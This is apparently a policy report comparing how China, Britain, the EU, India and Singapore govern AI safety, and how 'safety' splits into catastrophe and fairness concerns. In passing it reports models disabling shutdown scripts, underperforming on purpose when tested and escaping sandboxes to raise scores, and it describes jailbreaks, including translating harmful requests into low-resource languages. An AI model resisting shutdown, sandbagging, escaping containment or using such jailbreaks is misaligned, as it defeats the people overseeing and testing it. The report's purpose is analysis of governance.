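*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists several countermeasures that the second version of the framework also proposes. It says developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework gives much less advice on open-weight models. It warns that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but it recommends only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

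TC260 developed a third version of its framework with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version is more specific about loss of control because there were more incidents to describe. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse on tests when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last of these matches incidents that American developers disclosed in 2026. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should be alert to whether its progress will exceed their ability to control it.

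But the same document makes innovation the "first priority". It calls for research into norms that countries could agree on for catastrophic risk, so those norms do not yet exist.

The framework also shows how broad the Chinese idea of safety is. The word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so TC260 can list very different problems together: biased algorithms, models that deceive their testers, users who trick a model into producing illegal information, and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. A Western reader would probably put these under fairness, loss of control, censorship and trade policy. National security can also mean protection from foreign AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos endangered China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

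People disagree about whether documents like this are meant mainly for foreigners. The framework comes with an official English translation, and its first version was presented as part of China's global AI diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released the second version at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the first had led to a draft list of technical standards within four months. This is good evidence that officials use the framework, though the standards they finished first were about labelling AI-generated content, not loss of control.

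### What binds Chinese developers

The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. The binding rules come mostly from the CAC, and Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the rules' main purpose. Privacy, discrimination and jobs are lesser concerns.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Technical standards give the details. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the main standard, was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a TC260 document of February 2024 that lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls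 to overthrow the state, and the second is discrimination.

That 2024 document explains how to test a model. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

China requires models to pass a test with a fixed pass mark, which no American federal rule does. The test mainly covers speech, so a model could pass it and still be good at hacking. Regulators could add a serious test for dangerous abilities to the same procedure, including questions about making pathogens, without a new law.

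The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A state laboratory, a military contractor or a company that keeps its best model for internal research can build that model without taking this test, although a loss of control might first happen in such places.

Enforcement has become stricter in China. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties against apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both for breaking labelling rules. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) also attributes the stricter enforcement to labelling requirements, and to new rules for particular industries.

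Other measures come closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and saying that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China's highest court has also set out who is liable when AI causes harm. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that for generative software a victim must show that the provider was at fault, while robots face a stricter standard. According to the official commentary on the court's opinion, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer owes. Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful, but only for harms that leave someone able to sue.

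China may yet pass a general AI law. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life of a system, Caixin reports. Officials have made similar promises before. In March, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* described it as more likely that legislators would keep adding AI clauses to existing laws, as they had when they revised the Cybersecurity Law.

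### Britain's two strategies

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan for investment, skills and adoption. The government wrote in it that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It promised to keep assessing the risk but placed no duty on developers.

Britain's current AI plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, emphasises growth. The investor Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. They include a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, new zones for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) describes the plan as heavily focused on investment, with £2 billion of government money for infrastructure. The plan's most important safety recommendation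 is to keep supporting and expanding what is now the AI Security Institute. It therefore leaves safety to the institute, which is reasonable as long as the institute has the means to do the work.

### The AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In 2025 the institute's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At that rate it would cost £330 million over five years, about a sixth of the £2 billion for infrastructure. Few other governments spend close to this share on safety.

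The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, and studies whether people can keep control of them. It also built Inspect, a free testing platform that companies, universities and other governments use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of more than 30 systems and reports that the institute's researchers found a way around the safeguards of every one, though some were much harder than others. For two models released six months apart, experts needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier one and more than seven hours from the later one. Developers can evidently make jailbreaks much more difficult when they try, but a determined group of terrorists could still spend seven hours on one.

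The institute also tests Chinese models. In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of the institute's sandbox (a closed test environment) during an examination, The Straits Times reports. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, so the institute did not need its permission to test one. But the institute can examine closed models before release only if the developer agrees, and it has no power to delay a release whatever it finds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated so far, but a company that expected a bad result could decline.

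The institute covers only one of the two meanings of safety. Kraus writes that it promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but announced when it changed its name in 2025 that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Britain, fairness in AI falls mostly under older laws. An employer whose software rejects women unfairly can face a claim under the Equality Act 2010, and the data protection regulator can investigate automated decisions. In February 2025, the government published an *AI Playbook* with advice on safe use for the public sector, but the advice isn't legally binding.

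### The British bill that has not arrived

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. A year later it had not introduced a bill, and Kraus noted that ministers kept delaying the law but had published the Opportunities Action Plan. In April 2026 Heijmans and colleagues found several draft bills on hold, including one that would create an "AI Authority" to centralise regulation.

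That last bill came from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, and had little chance without government support, so its failure is weaker evidence of ministers' intentions than the fact that they have no bill of their own. Heijmans and colleagues also go too far when they call British regulation of AI "virtually absent", because equality, data protection and consumer laws apply to AI too. But the description is accurate for catastrophic risk, since a company could train a frontier model in Britain today and release it without telling anyone what it can do.

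### The European Union's growth plan

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. Like the British plan, it is mainly about computing power, data, skills and adoption. The Commission wants to raise €200 billion in public and private investment. Of this, €20 billion would go to up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The part on regulation is mostly about making the rules easier to follow, for instance through a help desk for companies.

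The plan could leave safety out because the EU already had a law on it. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to any developer that sells or releases a model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. It also binds public bodies, so a public consortium that trained a very large model in one of the gigafactories and released it for general use would have the same duties as OpenAI.

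### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced abilities. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

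These duties are broad, so in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains one way to meet them. Its safety chapter applies to the providers of models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They call it the best framework of its kind in the world. They are judging their own work, but it is difficult to name a stronger framework with legal backing. The code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

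According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the code requires signatories to base each decision to continue or stop development, release or use on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

Of the rules in force in these countries, the EU's come closest to meeting the five conditions for safety provisions. Their main weakness is the threshold for stopping work, because each developer decides for itself what risk is acceptable and may relax that standard under pressure from a competitor. The Commission can challenge the developer's decision, but it will need experts who understand the model as well as the company does.

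Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

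### The new European timetable

The Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU finalised it in the summer of 2026. The amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which cover AI in decisions such as hiring, credit, exam marking and welfare benefits. The rules require developers to check training data for bias and let a person oversee the system. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, put the delay at 16 months. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the delay is a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. Mills gives the same new deadlines.

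| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| August 2026 | Transparency rules; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
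| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The AI Act's duties on catastrophic risk already apply, but a job applicant rejected by biased software must wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections. This order is surprising because the EU is known for caring more about rights and discrimination than about extreme risks, and most of the Act's text is about everyday uses that raise those concerns. In the meantime, existing EU laws on discrimination and personal data protect the applicant, but they don't require the software's developer to check for bias in advance.

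The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Critics said the EU was giving in to industry. In early 2025, as Kraus mentions, the Commission had also withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. Both decisions weakened fairness-focused safety more than they weakened the rules for frontier models.

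### The IndiaAI Mission

India's main growth programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest of its seven parts provides computing power at subsidised prices, and others pay for Indian models, datasets, training and start-ups. The seventh is "Safe and Trusted AI".

The cabinet's budget gives that last pillar 204.6 million rupees, or about $2.5 million:

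204.6 million ÷ 103.7 billion ≈ 0.2 percent

India budgets 45.6 billion rupees for computing, 223 times as much as for AI safety. The comparison is a little unfair because processors are expensive, a university team can do useful research on bias for very little money, and safety researchers may also use the subsidised computers. Still, a frontier developer can spend more than $2.5 million on testing one model, so India's safety budget could not pay for regular testing of frontier models on the British scale.

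The first projects dealt mostly with harms from systems already in use. In 2024 the mission chose teams to work on reducing bias, explaining AI decisions, auditing algorithms and making models forget specific data. A second group in 2025 added deepfake detection, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models and a study of gender bias in models that advise farmers. The farming study illustrates what safety usually means in Indian policy. It concerns harms that tests for bioweapons would not detect. For example, a chatbot that assumes every farmer is a man might give a woman advice about loans or land that she cannot use.

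### India's guidelines and safety institute

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their seven principles include "Fairness and Equity" and "Innovation over Restraint". The second means that, other things being equal, India should prefer responsible innovation to caution. The ministry recommends no new AI law for now, arguing that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover many of the risks.

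The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, along with malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency and threats to national security. But they recommend that India develop its own way of assessing risk, based on evidence of actual harm there. That is sensible for deepfakes and biased lending software, which have already harmed people, but it is a poor method for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the evidence would arrive too late to prevent it.

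India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025. The institute has a small centre and depends on universities and other partners for most of the research, which suits its budget. Its work is supposed to reflect Indian conditions, including the country's many languages and differences of caste, religion and region, which foreign tests for bias usually ignore.

India's stress on local languages matters for preventing misuse as well as for fairness to people who don't speak English. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When an attacker could try several of these languages, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but India has good reason to test them in all 22 of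 its official languages, since few foreign laboratories will do it first.

India has a few binding rules. Amendments that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated content and shorten the deadline for removing unlawful material to three hours. Most duties under a 2023 data protection law will apply from 2027. Neither the amendments nor the law covers dangerous abilities in frontier models.

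India's strictest rule on releasing AI came on 1 March 2024, when the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering the public AI models that were still unreliable or under test. Start-ups and investors objected, lawyers doubted that the advice had any legal force, and the ministry withdrew the demand two weeks later.

### Singapore's approach

Singapore makes safety part of its growth strategy. Its second National AI Strategy, from December 2023, lists a "trusted environment" among ten "enablers", alongside computing power, data and talent. Heijmans and colleagues highlight the country's strong emphasis on safety, standards and guidelines, and its support for testing open-source models.

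In 2022 Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a set of tools that companies can use to test their systems for fairness, reliability and other qualities. A research centre at Nanyang Technological University became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Late that year, officials invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, including Singapore's SEA-LION, which the government had funded. Few state-backed programmes help outsiders find faults in their own models. Singapore has also worked on catastrophic risks. In 2025 it hosted the researchers who wrote the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which includes the problem of keeping control of very capable systems.

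Almost all of this is voluntary. Singapore has no general AI law, although a 2024 act bans deepfakes of election candidates. It also has no frontier developer to regulate, so it gives up little by promoting tests, and companies that want to sell trustworthy products may welcome them. Singapore shows that a growth strategy can include safety without any obvious drawback, but it is unclear whether the government would keep to this if a Singaporean company were competing at the frontier.

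The table lists the most important measures in each place as of late 2026. "Binding force" refers to rules on AI developers and on companies that use AI, not to governments' promises about their own conduct.

| | Catastrophe-focused safety | Fairness-focused safety | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Framework names loss of control and weapons misuse; norms for catastrophic risk still under study | Framework lists bias as a risk; public chatbots must avoid discriminatory content | Strong on content and labelling; weak on catastrophic risk |
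| Britain | AI Security Institute tests frontier models | Older equality and data protection laws; the institute does not focus on bias | None specific to frontier models; companies choose whether to cooperate with tests |
| European Union | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control | Some bans in force; main rules on hiring, credit and benefits start in December 2027 | Strong for frontier models, with fines; delayed for high-risk uses |
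| India | Guidelines mention loss of control; very little money for work on it | Main concern, with projects on bias, inclusion and local languages | Weak; binding rules cover labelling, unlawful content and personal data |
| Singapore | Safety institute and international research priorities | Testing tools and exercises on cultural bias | Weak; mostly voluntary, with a ban on election deepfakes |

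## Does safety mean preventing catastrophe or preventing bias and exclusion?

Researchers use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe and preventing bias and exclusion, and also for a lot of ordinary engineering. At the first international AI summit, in 2023, governments promised to work on both catastrophic risks and bias. Since 2025 Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, and officials in both countries now talk mostly about security. Security covers weapons and hacking but can leave out bias and loss of control.

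### How one word came to cover both

Engineers defined safety long before AI. An international standard calls it "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so someone has to decide how much risk people should tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first risk analysis methods. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

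AI researchers adopted the word "safety" in the 2010s. Some studied accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Others, influenced by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worried about controlling machines far more capable than people. Research on bias grew at the same time, mostly under the names "fairness" and "AI ethics". In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Officials who wanted one phrase for all these concerns used "safe and trustworthy AI".

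In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. After that, many people took "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that this narrower meaning may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general. The last problem is the most serious for governments, because a minister who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction may also reject a rule about testing hospital software.

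### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested the narrow view by reviewing the research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383, about one in seven, after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field.

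They labelled each paper by reading it in full and adding to their list of keywords as they went. They then sorted the papers into eight types of risk, starting from a scheme by DeepMind. The most common type comes first:

| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Faulty or unusual data leads to a wrong answer |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions, or notice when it breaches privacy |
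| Misspecification | The designers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system's goals do not match what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone tricks the system or poisons its training data |
| Changing conditions | The world changes after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | The system resists correction or tampers with its own reward |

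The few papers directly about existential risk are in the last and smallest group, so published safety research is much wider than the extinction debate. But the search partly explains the size of the difference. "Robust" is the usual term in statistics for methods that can cope with noisy data, so a search for it was bound to find many papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that the review leaves out most preprints, company reports and forum posts, where researchers publish much of their work on loss of control.

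The review's search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", so its results cannot show how much research there is on fairness. Most of the work it found is reliability engineering, which is useful to both sides of the dispute and specific to neither. For example, it can help a model handle an unusual scan in a hospital or an unusual radar signal in an army.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

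The main argument for focusing on catastrophe is that some harms can't be corrected afterward. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. The same method can work for a biased lending program, since the bank can correct it and compensate the applicants. Nobody could learn from human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so precautions against them have to work the first time.

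The pace of AI development makes this harder, because AI can change a great deal in the years it can take to pass a law. When governments met in 2023, a model breaking out of its test environment and into a real company's systems was mostly hypothetical. By 2026, several American developers had reported cases.

The usual way of measuring risk can also hide a catastrophe. Suppose a technology had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would be:

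1 ÷ 100,000 = 10 deaths per million people per year

That is a tenth of Starr's limit, so the technology would pass. Most people would still find it much worse than one that killed the same number of people on average, but one at a time, because it could leave no survivors or later generations. Starr allowed for this by separating individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of a single event with many deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West write that democracies consider both.

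They are much less convinced by the case for AI catastrophe, which they think relies on hypothetical scenarios and undefined terms. They point out that developers promise a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating what probability would be acceptable. Established industries set numerical limits. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent. The system that the UN's computing centre built on Apertus, the Swiss model, failed on 12.8 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests according to one judge, so it would not reach the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the scale was designed for equipment faults and the test used requests chosen to cause trouble.

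Developers should define their limits better. But the lack of a reliable number for the risk is a poor reason to ignore the danger. Engineers first estimated the risks of nuclear power when they had very few reactor accidents to count.

### The case for putting present harm first

Bias and exclusion have already harmed identifiable people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it selected some of them with a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many families fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. The parents could tell a court what had happened and officials whether they had received compensation. Testing the program for dangerous abilities would not have helped them, because it was a simple program without any such abilities.

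Work on present harms can also prepare a government for larger ones. It trains inspectors, gives courts experience with technical evidence and gets agencies used to keeping records. The African governments discussed in *Iluobe and Selvan* had strategies that dealt mostly with near-term harms, and they could build on that experience later.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can worsen other existential risks. For example, a country where AI-generated lies have destroyed trust in health officials would respond badly to a deadly pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are, so it is better evidence that present harms and existential risks are connected than that work on bias is a good way to prevent extinction.

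Putting present harm first has the same weakness as India's guidelines, since evidence of a catastrophe would arrive too late to prevent it.

### Four questions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

People often describe this as a dispute between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix four questions:

1. Does the concern involve today's systems or much more advanced ones?
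2. Will the effects come soon or far in the future?
3. Is the evidence fairly certain or speculative?
4. Does the concern include harms of every size or only extreme ones?

The severity and duration of a harm need not depend on how advanced the technology is. Biased hiring software is current technology with well-documented faults, but it could affect the pay gap between ethnic groups for decades. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) lists race relations among the long-term issues in its summary of the paper. A pathogen designed with a chatbot's help would be an extreme harm, but designing it might not require a more advanced model than today's.

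Separating the questions can make a disagreement easier to settle. Two officials may agree that a bioweapon would be terrible and that a current model might help someone build one, but disagree about the evidence, in which case they can commission a test. The answers can also change over time. Loss of control was a question about future systems in 2020, but since the incidents of 2026 it has partly concerned current ones.

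### Does concern about one reduce concern about the other?

Critics of catastrophe-focused safety often argue that it distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws attention away from the harm AI does today.

Both steps are doubtful. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing worry about extinction. More investment would not necessarily mean less work on current harms. The argument is stronger about technology executives. One who warns of extinction, opposes regulation and offers to police his own company may well distract politicians from its existing products. But companies also worry about immediate harms that damage their brands. The paper adds that OpenAI's agreements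 restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which does not fit a plan to draw attention to distant ones.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's current harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, it made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

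That difference matters because a person can worry about one problem without worrying less about the other, but an institute with 100 researchers has to divide their time between the two. The experiments did not track budgets or staffing, which would be better evidence of whether attention to one concern reduces attention to the other in government.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, ranging from discrimination to extinction. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. The researchers concluded that governments would best address public concern by working on all of these kinds of risk. A single survey cannot show whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another, but this one gives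 governments little reason to think that voters want them to choose between preventing catastrophe and preventing discrimination.

Since 2025, American officials have removed fairness from their programmes and played down the word "safety" at the same time. This also fits the distraction theory badly, because if the two concerns were competing for attention, one should have gained when the other lost.

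### Four summit declarations

The declarations from four international AI summits show how official language changed. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and France hosted the next two. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

| Summit | Catastrophe and control | Bias and inclusion | Who signed |
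|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and problems of control | Fairness and bias mitigation | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers name weapons, deception and models that evade oversight | Inclusivity is one of three main goals | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; more than 25 and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China signed neither |
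| Paris, 2025 | No mention of either | Digital divides, gender equality and linguistic diversity | About 60 countries, including China and India; not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No mention of either | Affordable access, skills and local use | 87 countries in the first list, including the US, Britain, China and Russia |

At Bletchley, governments addressed both meanings of safety but planned joint work only on preventing catastrophe. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories call fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but the joint programme at the end covers only frontier models.

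Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised that a model might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to identify the points at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The Paris statement has no such thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* puts the number of countries at 61.

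The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and US AI Safety Institute staff were not invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Britain complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did too little on national security. In June the G7, a group of large democracies, issued an AI statement that did not contain the word "safety", Kraus notes.

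The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI" but does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "bias". The section recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total of 91 countries and organisations.

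The declaration with the least about harm attracted the most governments. This is probably partly because a group of 87 countries will agree on less than a group of 28. The hosts' priorities mattered too, and India wanted a summit about development. So the declarations are good evidence of what governments were willing to sign together, but weaker evidence of what each one believed.

The meaning of "inclusion" also changed between the summits. At Bletchley, it partly concerned how AI systems treat people, as when hiring software rejects qualified women. In Paris and New Delhi, it mostly concerned whether poorer countries and communities have access to AI at all. A government could meet the second aim by giving every village access to a chatbot, even if the chatbot gave women worse advice than men.

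Access can also conflict with preventing catastrophe. The Paris signatories favoured open models, which poor countries can download and adapt cheaply. But terrorists can download the same models, and developers cannot take them back. This conflict is harder to resolve than competition for attention, because widening access can itself make catastrophe harder to prevent.

### New names for the safety institutes

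Three days after the Paris summit, British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a stronger focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

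Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias. He later told Parliament that bias had never been central to the institute and that his department dealt with it elsewhere, for instance through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). His account is hard to reconcile with the government's 2023 promise that the institute would study bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" by the decision to drop bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A competition can produce useful tools, but it does not replace a public body that regularly tests new models.

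Britain kept loss of control among its concerns. In the same statement to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with those risks.

The United States narrowed its programme further in March 2025, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent new instructions to the institute's outside scientific partners. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. It also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

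In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI, but only in the systems of foreign adversaries. An American model that deceived its own developer would fit that description less easily. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. That is a fair reading of Lutnick's statement, although CAISI still tests models for some catastrophic risks.

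The administration also redefined bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a July 2025 order barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that show partisan bias, which the order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. A company's attempt to stop its model from treating groups unequally could therefore count as bias. Because it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI", a keyword search could misclassify the order as a document about extinction.

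Using one name for both meanings may have reduced support for each. Kraus reports that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Someone who holds that view may oppose a test for bioweapons because its supporters use the same word as people who campaign against discrimination.

In May 2026, NIST announced that it was also renaming its partnership with outside organisations, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it had founded with more than 280 members. The new name is the NIST AI Consortium. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group, which has "Bias Effects" in its title, aims to make language models dependable for intelligence analysts. It still works on bias because biased answers could mislead those analysts, which is a different concern from unfairness to job applicants.

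The institutes' international network began in November 2024 with the aim of advancing AI safety, according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025 its members, nine countries and the EU, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They presented the change as a way to help the science of testing keep pace with AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name refers to methods rather than particular dangers, which may make it easier for governments with different priorities to stay. The members later met in Seoul to develop common testing practices, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

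### What "security" leaves out

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains the usual difference between the words. People talk about safety when a thing might be faulty in itself, such as an aircraft, and about security when they fear an attack. Applied to AI, security covers harms that have an attacker:

| Harm | Who is the attacker? | Does it count as security? |
|---|---|---|
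| A terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen | The terrorist | Yes |
| A spy steals a model's weights | The spy | Yes |
| Hiring software rejects qualified women | Nobody | Usually not |
| A medical model misreads scans | Nobody | Usually not |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Only the model | It depends on the government |

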